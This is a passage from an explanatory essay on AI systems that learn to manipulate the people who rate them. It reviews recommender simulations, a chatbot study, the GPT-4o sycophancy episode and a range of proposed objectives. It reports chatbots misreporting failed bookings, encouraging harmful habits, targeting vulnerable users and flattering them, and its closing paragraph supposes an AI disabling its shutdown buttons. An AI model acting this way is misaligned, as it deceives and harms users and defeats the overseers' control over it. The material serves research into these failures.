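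Suppose the cooking assistant learns from the diner's thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and she wants cake. It can bake her one, which pleases a preference she already has. If the oven is broken, it can tell her that a cake is on its way and collect the thumbs-up before she finds out. That corrupts the feedback, because her rating no longer reflects whether she got what she wanted. Or it can bring her round to toast, which changes what she wants. All three earn the same thumbs-up, but two questions tell them apart:

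| What the assistant does | Would she still approve if she knew all the facts? | Does the result satisfy her original preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Pleases her by baking a cake | Yes | Yes |
| Corrupts the feedback by lying about the oven | No | No |
| Changes what she wants from cake to toast | Yes | No |

Flattery is harder to classify because people's preferences conflict. Someone who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant may also want honest advice, so flattery satisfies one preference and frustrates the other. It can earn a high rating without changing either preference.

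### Simulated feeds

The early tests used recommender systems, which choose what to show people in a feed. In the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues, a simulated user's taste is an angle on a circle, and an item earns more engagement the more closely it matches that angle. Users start with tastes near 130°. They tend to pick items that suit them, but their choices are partly random. The researchers made users especially predictable when their tastes are near 80° or 270°. As in Russell's social media example, predictable users are easier to serve, so they bring more engagement.

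The users' tastes also change. After each selection of items, a user predicts what the feed will offer next and shifts toward tastes that those items would satisfy, while giving some weight to their current taste. Someone who expects a feed full of football, for example, starts to like football. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

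They then compared a recommender that used reinforcement learning to plan over the whole interaction with one that looked only one step ahead. The planner got more engagement (7.49 compared with 5.71), but its recommendations scored lower by the users' initial preferences (−0.08 compared with 1.99). It had gathered the users into one small region of the circle. The one-step system pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Users who saw random items drifted in the opposite direction, so the planner wasn't just following a change that would have happened anyway.

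This is a change in what the simulated users want, and the recommender learned to cause it without being instructed to. But the researchers acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The recommender couldn't have changed users' preferences if users didn't adapt to what they expected to see, and it would have had less incentive to do so if all tastes were equally predictable.

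In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) used a simpler model of people but got a more elaborate strategy. Their recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. The model represents each user as three click probabilities, one for each source. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Seeing a post from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

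The recommender learned to act in three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it used centrist and left-wing posts to identify the user's political leaning. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The assumed rule didn't move centrists, and the recommender showed them what they already liked. The same stages appeared with users it hadn't been trained on.

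The strategy gives up clicks early to gain more later, like the investment in the cost model. Showing the strong-left user eight right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones loses about 2.4 clicks. If this raised the user's click rate from 40% to the 75% limit, the last 15 posts would get 5.25 more clicks.

Even so, the strategy earned only slightly more reward than a crude alternative, which picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had the best record. The alternative may have done well partly because its random choices also polarised people a little by accident. The small advantage was still enough that the recommender learned to polarise people deliberately every time it was retrained.

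Kasirzadeh and Evans used a basic form of Q-learning because, given enough training, it is certain to approach the best policy. Large platforms use versions based on neural networks, which have no such guarantee. The experiment therefore shows that polarising people is the best policy in this simulation, but not whether a commercial system would find it. The result also depends on the rule about opposing posts, which Kasirzadeh and Evans took from studies of social media and call greatly simplified in their version. If opposing posts softened people's views instead, the strategy would lose clicks and the algorithm wouldn't learn it.

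The click probabilities also combine several things that the diner's case keeps separate. The paper uses "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, but a user who clicks on more left-wing posts may have new political goals or may just have come to believe that the other side is dangerous.

Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a useful test of whether a recommender system has learned to exploit its influence on users. Researchers train the system again in an environment where recommendations can't affect anyone's preferences. If it then recommends something different in the same situation, its influence on preferences was shaping the original policy. The test requires simulated users, because researchers can't stop recommendations from affecting real users' preferences.

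Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much recommenders harmfully influence people's preferences in practice. A field study could compare similar people who use different feeds, but it would record only their clicks, and inferring their tastes from clicks requires further assumptions.

### Chatbots that learn from ratings

A chatbot has more ways to influence someone than a feed does. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each batch of conversations, training made replies like those in the best-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst-rated ones less likely. The updated chatbot then held the next batch.

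The researchers built four settings, and the chatbot learned something different in each:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do | How it earned the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to continue a harmful habit and rewards approval | Encourage the habit | Pleased an existing urge |
| Politics | Holds a view and rewards agreement | Agree, however extreme the view | Pleased an existing preference |
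| Booking | Can't see that the booking has failed and dislikes hearing about errors | Claim success, or put the user off the trip | Corrupted the feedback, and perhaps changed a want |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks so that the user tries it | Changed a decision, and perhaps a want |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although nobody had asked for it and the original model rarely behaved this way outside the advice setting. Random variation in the replies and a rating that favoured the worse ones were enough to produce it. This supports the premise that a system can learn to manipulate people on its own.

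The evidence that these systems raise their ratings by changing what people want is much weaker. The closest case is the advice setting, where a user might ask, for instance, whether online bingo is a safe way to relax after work. In the simulation, users who go ahead with the harmful activity have a good time, which can raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. The chatbot changes what the user does, largely by withholding facts, but the user's enjoyment is built into the simulation.

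These users also exist for only one or two exchanges, so they have no lasting tastes for the chatbot to change. Williams and colleagues therefore call what they found "feedback gaming", in which a system exploits flaws in how people give ratings. They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in people's preferences or values.

### Singling out the vulnerable

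Most people in real therapy wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to drink, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, some of whom rewarded harmful approval while the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, like the notes a commercial assistant keeps. The profiles of vulnerable users suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the therapist.

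Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the others appropriate advice. Two people with nearly identical problems could get opposite replies because of a line about character in their profiles. The chatbot could also learn to use other differences between the two groups when the profiles didn't mention gullibility.

This experiment suggests that a chatbot can learn through training to identify the people who are easy to influence, even if almost everyone else is too hard to influence. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would see very little wrong. On standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as it had before training.

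As one of two kinds of fix, the researchers mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to as much as 75% of the total. This did little to stop the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so developers might have trusted it more.

The other fix used a second AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. This tactic is closer to changing what people want than lying about the booking was.

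Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The chatbot hadn't written out any reasoning during training, so training hadn't rewarded these justifications. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone.

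The study by Williams and colleagues involved no real people, but it cites one by Wen and colleagues that did. In that study, training on human ratings led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions. This is further evidence of corrupted feedback, because the evaluators wanted correct answers throughout and the models got better at convincing them that wrong answers were correct.

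### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, fed their anger, confirmed their doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

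OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5. Training can therefore start to favour flattery even if the users and the model's abilities stay the same.

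OpenAI's checks didn't catch the problem. The results of its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

So the kind of feedback that probably helped cause the problem also made it harder to notice. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

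The update mainly pleased users by giving them more of the agreement they already liked. Some of them may have ended up angrier or more impulsive, but OpenAI's account contains no measurements of what they wanted before and after. The update was also available for only a few days, which is little time for a lasting change in preferences.

### Real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team had AI models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns. On a test set, more than 95% of the classifications were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale.

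The study looked for three kinds of harm: false beliefs, value judgments that don't reflect the person's own values, and actions that don't fit those values. A single conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. For example, a person who keeps asking Claude whether they are a good person is relying on Claude to make a value judgment for them, whether or not its answer changes their mind.

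Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe category, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. Usually people asked Claude to confirm something they already suspected, such as a plot against them, and it did so rather than inventing falsehoods of its own.

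The researchers also found signs that harm had occurred. People appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and to have taken actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. In the second group, people had often sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their values seem to have been intact, since they used them to judge what they had done.

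The study found no case of Claude distorting someone's value judgments in those 1.5 million conversations. That isn't strong evidence that it never happens. The method depends on people expressing regret within the same conversation, and someone whose wants have changed, like Alice, may have nothing to regret. The definition also compares people's judgments with their own values, so it's unclear how it would apply to someone whose values had changed.

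Sharma and colleagues then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own, probably because those signs often included regret.

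A system trained directly on these ratings would therefore learn to avoid influence that people notice and regret soon enough to give a thumbs-down. The ratings would give it no reason to avoid influence that people don't notice or that they come to approve of, and a successful change in someone's preferences could be of either kind.

Instead of using raw ratings as the reward, developers often train a preference model to predict which of several replies people would favour, and use its predictions. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful influence, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and examined which ones the preference model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't change the rate of harmful ones much, so the reward neither encouraged harmful influence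 nor reliably discouraged it.

### Does the effect grow with capability?

A fairly weak model can learn to manipulate people from ratings that favour manipulation, as the Llama experiment showed. Williams and colleagues found the same in Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. But they tuned the training less carefully for Gemma, so the results don't show whether larger models learn to manipulate more.

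The effect of planning further ahead is also unclear. In the 2022 recommender simulation, the system that planned over the whole interaction influenced people more than the short-sighted one. In the chatbot experiments, extending training conversations from one or two steps to as many as ten didn't noticeably increase harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve, which is reasonable, but their experiments don't yet support it.

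In the rated Claude conversations, the potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. More capable models may partly explain the rise. But it continued over several months, and the people giving ratings may have changed or become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models could also produce such a rise without influencing anyone more, because if fewer people complain about basic mistakes, troubling conversations make up a larger share of rated conversations.

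Newer models also differ in how they behave when a company tells them to push a product. In sales experiments by Jiang and colleagues, when models were openly given a company goal, GPT-4.1-mini pushed it in 67% of replies, GPT-5.4-mini in 31% and GPT-6.1-sol in almost none. But the newest Gemini model in the study readily used customers' distress and money worries against them. These models were following instructions, so the results don't show what they would learn from ratings, but they suggest that developers' choices can outweigh any general trend as models become more capable.

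None of these experiments tests whether a more capable system would change people rather than serve them, because most of them limit how well the system can serve the user. In the booking setting, the booking tool always fails, so even a very capable chatbot can't get the user a ticket. It can only admit the failure, hide it or make the user want something else. This matches the last row of the cost model's table, where S can't rise. With a working tool, a more capable chatbot might have booked the flight.

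## Can an objective be written that gives no reason to change people?

The booking chatbot talked people out of their trips because that got it a better rating than admitting failure. A developer could try to write an objective that never rewards changing what someone wants, but people often pay for help changing what they want. Someone who takes a course on opera hopes to end up liking opera more, and someone in therapy may hope to stop wanting a drink. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main thing a teaching assistant or therapy chatbot offers.

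### When earlier and later selves disagree

Natural Bob thinks the AI should never show him conspiracy theories, even if he later becomes a believer, while Believing Bob thinks it should always show them, even if he later stops. No policy is best by both standards, so the case is normatively ambiguous. Whoever writes the objective has to favour one Bob or find a compromise.

The numbers in the model can't show whether influence is acceptable, because they are the same for Diana and her personal trainer as for Bob. Carroll and colleagues imagine an environment that starts at random as either Bob's case or Diana's. If the right thing is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, any objective that depends only on the mathematical structure will get at least one of them wrong. They accept the objection that the model is incomplete and that whatever makes the two cases different should appear in the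 rewards. But they doubt that developers could get all of this information from people, who would be reporting their rewards while tired or convinced of a conspiracy.

Bob's case looks easy because he seems to have been misled, but the paper also gives an example in which nobody is misled. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy, and he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would hate living as a poet once he became one.

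The example adapts one from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Parfit's version, a man wanted to be a poet when he was young but has simply lost the desire. When he had it, he wanted to write poems whether or not the desire lasted. Parfit asks whether the old desire still gives him any reason to write. If it doesn't, it is hard to see why an assistant should hold people to what they wanted when they installed it.

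Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like the members of a group and combines their preferences in a weighted average. That would settle Derek's case once someone had chosen the weights and put both Dereks' preferences on a common scale. Nora Ammann asks which changes of value are legitimate, which shifts the focus to how a change came about. Diana's change might then count as legitimate and Bob's not, if Diana could have ignored the nudge and lies turned Bob into a believer. But rewards in the 2024 model score only states and actions, so they can't directly score the change from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding this as an extension.

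### Eight objectives

The same paper compares eight objectives, including the real-time and initial reward objectives mentioned above. Training a chatbot on human ratings is closest to another of the eight, final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it has already affected them.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Appeal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | They are the one living through it | Pays for changes that raise later scores |
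| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | The AI can shape the judge, and earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | The AI can't alter the judge | Can freeze people as they are, or push them away from what they were |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would probably have been at that step without the AI | Leaves room for people to develop | Gives up on helping them develop any further, and can still push them elsewhere |
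| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but preferences must develop exactly as they would without the AI | Rules out influence | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with no thought for later steps | The AI can't invest in changing anyone | Allows quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the AI less useful |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Works if they choose well | They have to choose, and the AI may still push people away from the chosen set |
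| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, none of whom may do worse than without the AI | No self loses | One objection can block everything except inaction |

The next table gives the best policy under seven of them when Bob starts as his natural self, Diana starts tired and the interaction lasts at least three steps. It leaves out privileged reward, which depends on the set chosen.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Diana |
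|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show him conspiracy theories | Leave him alone | Nudge her |
| Final | Show him conspiracy theories | Push him into poetry until the last step | Nudge her |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her alone |
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |
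| Myopic | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

Bob and Diana get the same treatment in every row, as they must. The two objectives that spare both Bob and Derek do so because an AI following them never acts.

The oddest result is Derek's under final reward. The AI keeps him writing poems for as long as it can, then stops just before the end. He goes back to dreaming of being a poet, and by the standards he then holds, all those miserable steps were a success.

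Easier persuasion would also damage final reward more than the other objectives. An AI that maximises real-time reward has to keep renewing a change that fades, whereas under final reward the change has to last only until the person judges the result. Bob's AI would turn him into a believer even if the interaction had a single step.

Privileged reward might work better as AI becomes more capable. Its best-known versions aim at what someone would want if they knew more and thought faster, or if they were fully informed, impartial and calm. A more capable AI could presumably predict this better. But no such person exists to confirm the prediction, and the philosopher Roderick Firth, who worked on the idea, thought the ideal judge would have to be omniscient.

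### Initial reward can still change people

Scoring everything by θ₀ removes the direct reason to change θ, because changing the diner's preferences no longer changes the dinner's score. Carroll and colleagues show that other reasons to change θ can remain.

One problem with initial reward is lock-in, where the AI holds people to the preferences they started with. If Bob is already a believer when the AI starts work, it maximizes initial reward by keeping him one. If he loses his beliefs by chance, the AI does best by drawing him back in, even though he now objects. Retraining the system on his latest preferences may not help, since by then he will again say he wants more of the same. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned what its user wanted on the first day may go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question.

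In the *Overcooked* kitchen, the robot even has a reason to prevent harmless experiences. A person who cares only about delivering soup might pass the onions and think of putting one in a pot. That would help the team's score, but the person would also come to like handling onions and might then deliver fewer plates. A robot that serves their original preference does best by blocking them from picking up the onion.

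Initial reward can also give the AI a reason to move people away from the preferences it scores them by. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one, because he always falls one short of his target. The AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and he then drinks two. That is exactly what he originally wanted, so his score by his original preference rises from −1 to 0. By his new preference, the same two units score −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target. Initial reward doesn't count that −5, just as it doesn't count the −10 per step that Derek suffers as a poet.

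The AI changes what Charlie wants because his wants drive his behaviour, and his behaviour affects the score. The causal-diagram result about fixed preferences doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that nothing the AI does can affect θ. A more capable assistant might not need to frighten Charlie. It could notice when he gets thirsty and leave a full glass on his desk. That scores 0, the same as frightening him, so the AI will use whichever method takes less effort.

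### When every possible self has a veto

The name ParetoUD combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability". To apply it, take a policy π and work out its expected total reward by each θ that the person could come to have. Do the same for inaction. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

expected reward of π by θ ≥ expected reward of inaction by θ, for every θ.

The next step discards any passing policy if another passing policy is better according to at least one θ and worse according to none. The AI may use any policy that remains.

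ParetoUD permits some influence. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI could talk Taylor into either career. The case is normatively ambiguous because the cook and the teacher would each rather have been encouraged toward their own career. But all the selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so ParetoUD allows the AI to encourage either choice. It compares each self's score only with another score from the same self, so different selves' scores don't need a common scale.

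The drawback is that a single dissenter can block any action. Natural Bob vetoes conspiracy theories, tired Diana vetoes nudges, and poet Derek vetoes encouragement. Believing Bob wants to veto inaction but can't, because inaction is the standard of comparison and always passes. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction in real situations, and that alignment then becomes trivial unless someone adds a view about which changes count as improvements.

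Greater capability could make this test easier or harder to pass. A more capable AI has more policies to choose from and may find one that satisfies everybody. But it can also bring about more possible selves, and each of them has a veto. Suppose it becomes able to turn someone into an ascetic who thinks comfort is corrupting. Even if it never does so, any policy that makes the person more comfortable than they would have been without the AI now fails the test, because the ascetic would object. Designers could exclude selves that only manipulation could produce, but then they would have to define manipulation.

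### What would you have said without me?

Armstrong and colleagues have a general method for preventing an AI from influencing which reward it is told to maximise. Suppose its instructions are to maximise whatever reward someone wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. The AI can't change what that person wrote. If the instructions refer to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the AI can write its own reward and put it in. But the designers could instead refer to what someone *would have* written in an hour's time if they had never turned the AI on. The AI can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note is not evidence of what the person would have written.

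The method works for any learning rule. The designers choose a default policy, such as staying switched off. For each possible environment μ, they work out the histories h that the default would produce there, and apply the original rule to those:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | default, μ) × P(R | h).

What the AI actually does and sees helps it only to judge which μ it is in. Whatever rule the designers started with, the result has the uninfluenceable form. (The comparison agent in the career grid came from this construction, with "walk straight to the mother" as the default.)

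A cooking assistant of this kind would serve the dish that the diner would have asked for tonight if she had never had an assistant, so it would gain nothing by trying to change her mind with remarks about sugar. But without an assistant, she might have been too tired to bake and got used to toast. People adapt their wants to what they can have, so the more an AI could offer them, the less useful it is to know what they would have wanted without it.

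The imagined diner also never learns anything from the real assistant. If the assistant notices a pattern in the real diner's symptoms and she finds out that she can't eat wheat, the imagined diner still asks for cake. Designers could choose a default in which the assistant passes on medical facts, but then they have to decide which facts it shares and how it words them.

A more capable AI would probably be better at predicting what the diner would have wanted without it. The diner with the AI and the diner without it would be nearly the same person after one evening, but after ten years they may have different jobs and friends. Even a perfect prediction would then describe someone whose tastes should count for little in deciding what to serve the actual diner.

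### Ignoring the route through her taste

In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives, in which designers use a causal diagram to decide which effects of an action should count. The designers mark the part of the world they don't want the assistant to use as a tool, here the diner's taste, and then trace the routes from the assistant's actions to its reward. Baking a better cake raises the reward directly, while talking about sugar raises it by changing her taste. The objective counts only the first effect, because the reward is calculated as if her taste had developed as it would under a default policy.

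Suppose toast is worth 3 by her default taste and 10 if the AI persuades her to like it more. After that persuasion, a real-time objective scores toast at 10, while the path-specific objective still scores it at 3 because it uses her default taste.

How well this works depends on how many of the AI's reasons to change people the designers remove. If they change only the scoring, the AI can still alter someone's wants to alter their behaviour, as with Charlie's water. To prevent that, the designers must make the AI plan as if Charlie would go on drinking one unit however much the AI frightened him. Its predictions are then deliberately wrong, so it will be worse at anything that depends on how people respond.

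An AI with no reason to change the diner also has no reason to avoid changing her. The assistant might bake her superb cake every night until she can't stand it, because its objective doesn't include the effect of the cakes on her taste. The proposal therefore works best where people's preferences are stable, meaning roughly that they won't be harmed unless someone tries to change them. Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real settings meet this condition, and point out that Farquhar's own simulated recommender didn't. Accidental effects also tend to grow with an AI's reach. An assistant that plans someone's meals, reading and friendships will change that person a good deal without trying.

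### Charging for each shift

A shift penalty covers accidental changes as well as intended ones. An earlier paper from Carroll's group, the 2022 study of simulated recommenders, estimates how a user's preferences would develop under a feed that the designers consider safe. It then penalises a recommender for moving users away from that path. The penalty requires a model of how preferences change, which the researchers trained on simulated users' histories.

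The earlier cost model suggests that a penalty large enough to stop the AI from changing people over a short horizon can fail over a longer one. With S fixed at 8, the very strong AI gains 20x − 2x² by shifting the diner to toast at a fraction x of dinners, so it shifts all of them. With a penalty of 25x, any shift would leave the AI worse off, so it leaves her alone. But if the horizon doubles to 20 dinners, the gain becomes 40x − 2x², or 15x − 2x² after the penalty. That is largest at x = 1, so the AI again shifts every dinner.

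With a penalty of 25x² instead, the best shift is about 37% of dinners, because tiny shifts incur almost no penalty. Doubling the horizon raises it to 74%, but setting C to 0, so that persuasion takes no effort, raises it only to 40%. A well-chosen penalty can therefore still work when persuasion becomes much easier, which is the development the original argument predicts. It is much less robust to a longer horizon or a bigger gap between the two rewards, and designers would have to keep raising it as either grew.

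They would also have to measure the shift. The penalty applies only to shifts their model detects, so an AI under pressure to score well will tend to find shifts the model misses.

### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran set a limit instead of a price. They regard some influence as natural and unavoidable, and their bounded-influence rule restricts its amount. The designers choose a baseline policy for comparison, which might be minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. At each step t, they compare the person's expected preferences under the AI with those under the baseline. Call the distance between the two Δ(t). The AI may use a policy only if

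Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step,

where B is a total budget and δ is a cap.

The diner's taste runs from 0 (always wants cake) to 1 (always wants toast), and her baseline is 0. With a budget of 5 for the total shift over 100 dinners and a cap of 0.1 at any one dinner, the assistant may hold her at 0.05 throughout, or at 0.1 for half the dinners. If each full unit of shift is worth A − S = 2 points per dinner, the assistant can gain at most 2 × 5 = 10 points, however persuasive it becomes, which is a stronger guarantee than a penalty gives.

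The budget relies on small shifts bringing small rewards, and often they don't. In Kunievsky's model of political persuasion, raising support for a policy from 48% to 50% can be enough to pass it. An AI that can choose which preferences to change within its budget will also look for the ones that matter most. Making the diner slightly readier to take its advice could bring far more reward than an equal shift on the toast scale, and the designers have to anticipate this when they choose how to measure distance. Ten assistants, each with its own budget, could also together move someone ten times as far as one could.

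Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far the person's preferences are from the baseline at each step, so the AI may move them straight to the limit. The formula also compares expected preferences, which lets opposite changes cancel out. Suppose the diner's baseline taste is 0.5 and an assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to turn her into a fanatic for cake or for toast. Her expected taste is still 0.5, so the formula counts this as no change. The definition of influence in the 2024 model avoids this cancellation by comparing the full range of paths her preferences might take.

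Bounded influence is one of five constraints in the paper, and some of the others depend on it. "Reflective endorsement" requires that people don't regret the outcome, judged by the preferences they end up with. An AI could meet this requirement by making people regret nothing, unless another rule limits how far it can change them. "Inner coherence" limits the conflict between someone's urges and their longer-term values. Alice's assistant could satisfy it by making her care less about her health. "Epistemic integrity", which forbids the AI to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind someone's preferences, would at least stop the assistant from lying about the eggs.

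Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline, the distance or any of the limits. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate if someone's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. They also argue that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows.

### Can the baseline last?

Natural shifts reward, counterfactual learning, path-specific objectives, penalties and budgets all need an estimate of what people would have been like without the AI's influence. As long as people can stop using AI, researchers can get this estimate from experiments. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Similar trials with AI assistants could measure the average shift without relying on anyone's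 model.

Such a trial compares people who have the system with people who don't, in a world where nearly everyone else has it. If AI systems teach children, write the news and advise the neighbours, taking away one person's assistant won't show what that person would have been like without AI.

Rewarding an AI for staying near a baseline can also give it a new reason to manipulate people. Suppose the diner would have tired of cake by spring if left alone, but the assistant's cakes are so good that she still loves them. To return her to the baseline, the assistant has to put her off cake. Constrained real-time reward requires this, because under it her preferences must develop exactly as they would have without the AI. A weak assistant could meet that requirement only by doing very little, while a strong one could do a great deal and then undo the effects on her mind. Under the formal definition,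 it wouldn't have influenced her at all.

### Protecting what people can do

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe an AI that tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of goals they might have. The AI is not given people's actual preferences and does not estimate them, which avoids the question of whose preferences should count.

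For each possible goal g, the AI estimates the probability V(g) that the person would achieve it if they tried. In the version that the paper tests, it squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm:

power = log₂ (V(g₁)² + V(g₂)² + …).

Someone who is sure to achieve whichever of two goals they choose has log₂ 2, or 1 bit, of power. Squaring the chance of achieving each goal gives extra weight to reliability. If the only two goals are toast and cake, and the diner can always get toast but her cakes rise only half the time, she has log₂ (1² + 0.5²), or about 0.32 bits. Teaching the assistant to bake properly would raise this to 1 bit. Persuading her to love toast would leave it at 0.32, because the calculation includes cake whether she wants it or not.

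So the objective doesn't reward the AI for making people easier to satisfy, however little effort that would take, and it doesn't require predicting what they would have wanted without the AI. Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power with a formula that gives the most weight to those who have the least. If two people have 1 bit of power each and one of them loses that bit, the total falls no matter how much the other gains.

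The AI also allows for human error. It models people as making more mistakes when they have more options, so it limits how many it offers. It may check a command before carrying it out, especially if the action is irreversible. In a small grid, a robot trained this way learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of the way so a human could pass. It learned this in all five training runs without knowing where the human wanted to go.

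Because the objective ignores people's goals, it counts the ability to get a dinner that nobody would ever order as much as the ability to get a favourite. It also doesn't directly protect the goals themselves. If the assistant turned the diner into someone who agreed to whatever it suggested, her measured power needn't fall, provided she could still get cake if she wanted it.

The AI may have reasons to influence people in other ways. It gains if they become better at pursuing whatever goals they have, so it could teach them or do something closer to the "override" in Armstrong and Mindermann's example. Heitzig and Potham find that it might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would lead everyone to a worse result. They suggest penalizing the AI for the gap between how people expect one another to behave and how they actually behave.

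Other side effects get worse as the AI becomes more capable. An AI that does research and shares its findings may gain more power than the people it is helping, because it understands some findings that they can't use. If it has a pause button and a button that destroys it, it will usually disable the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. An AI that believes it greatly empowers people might disable the pause button too.
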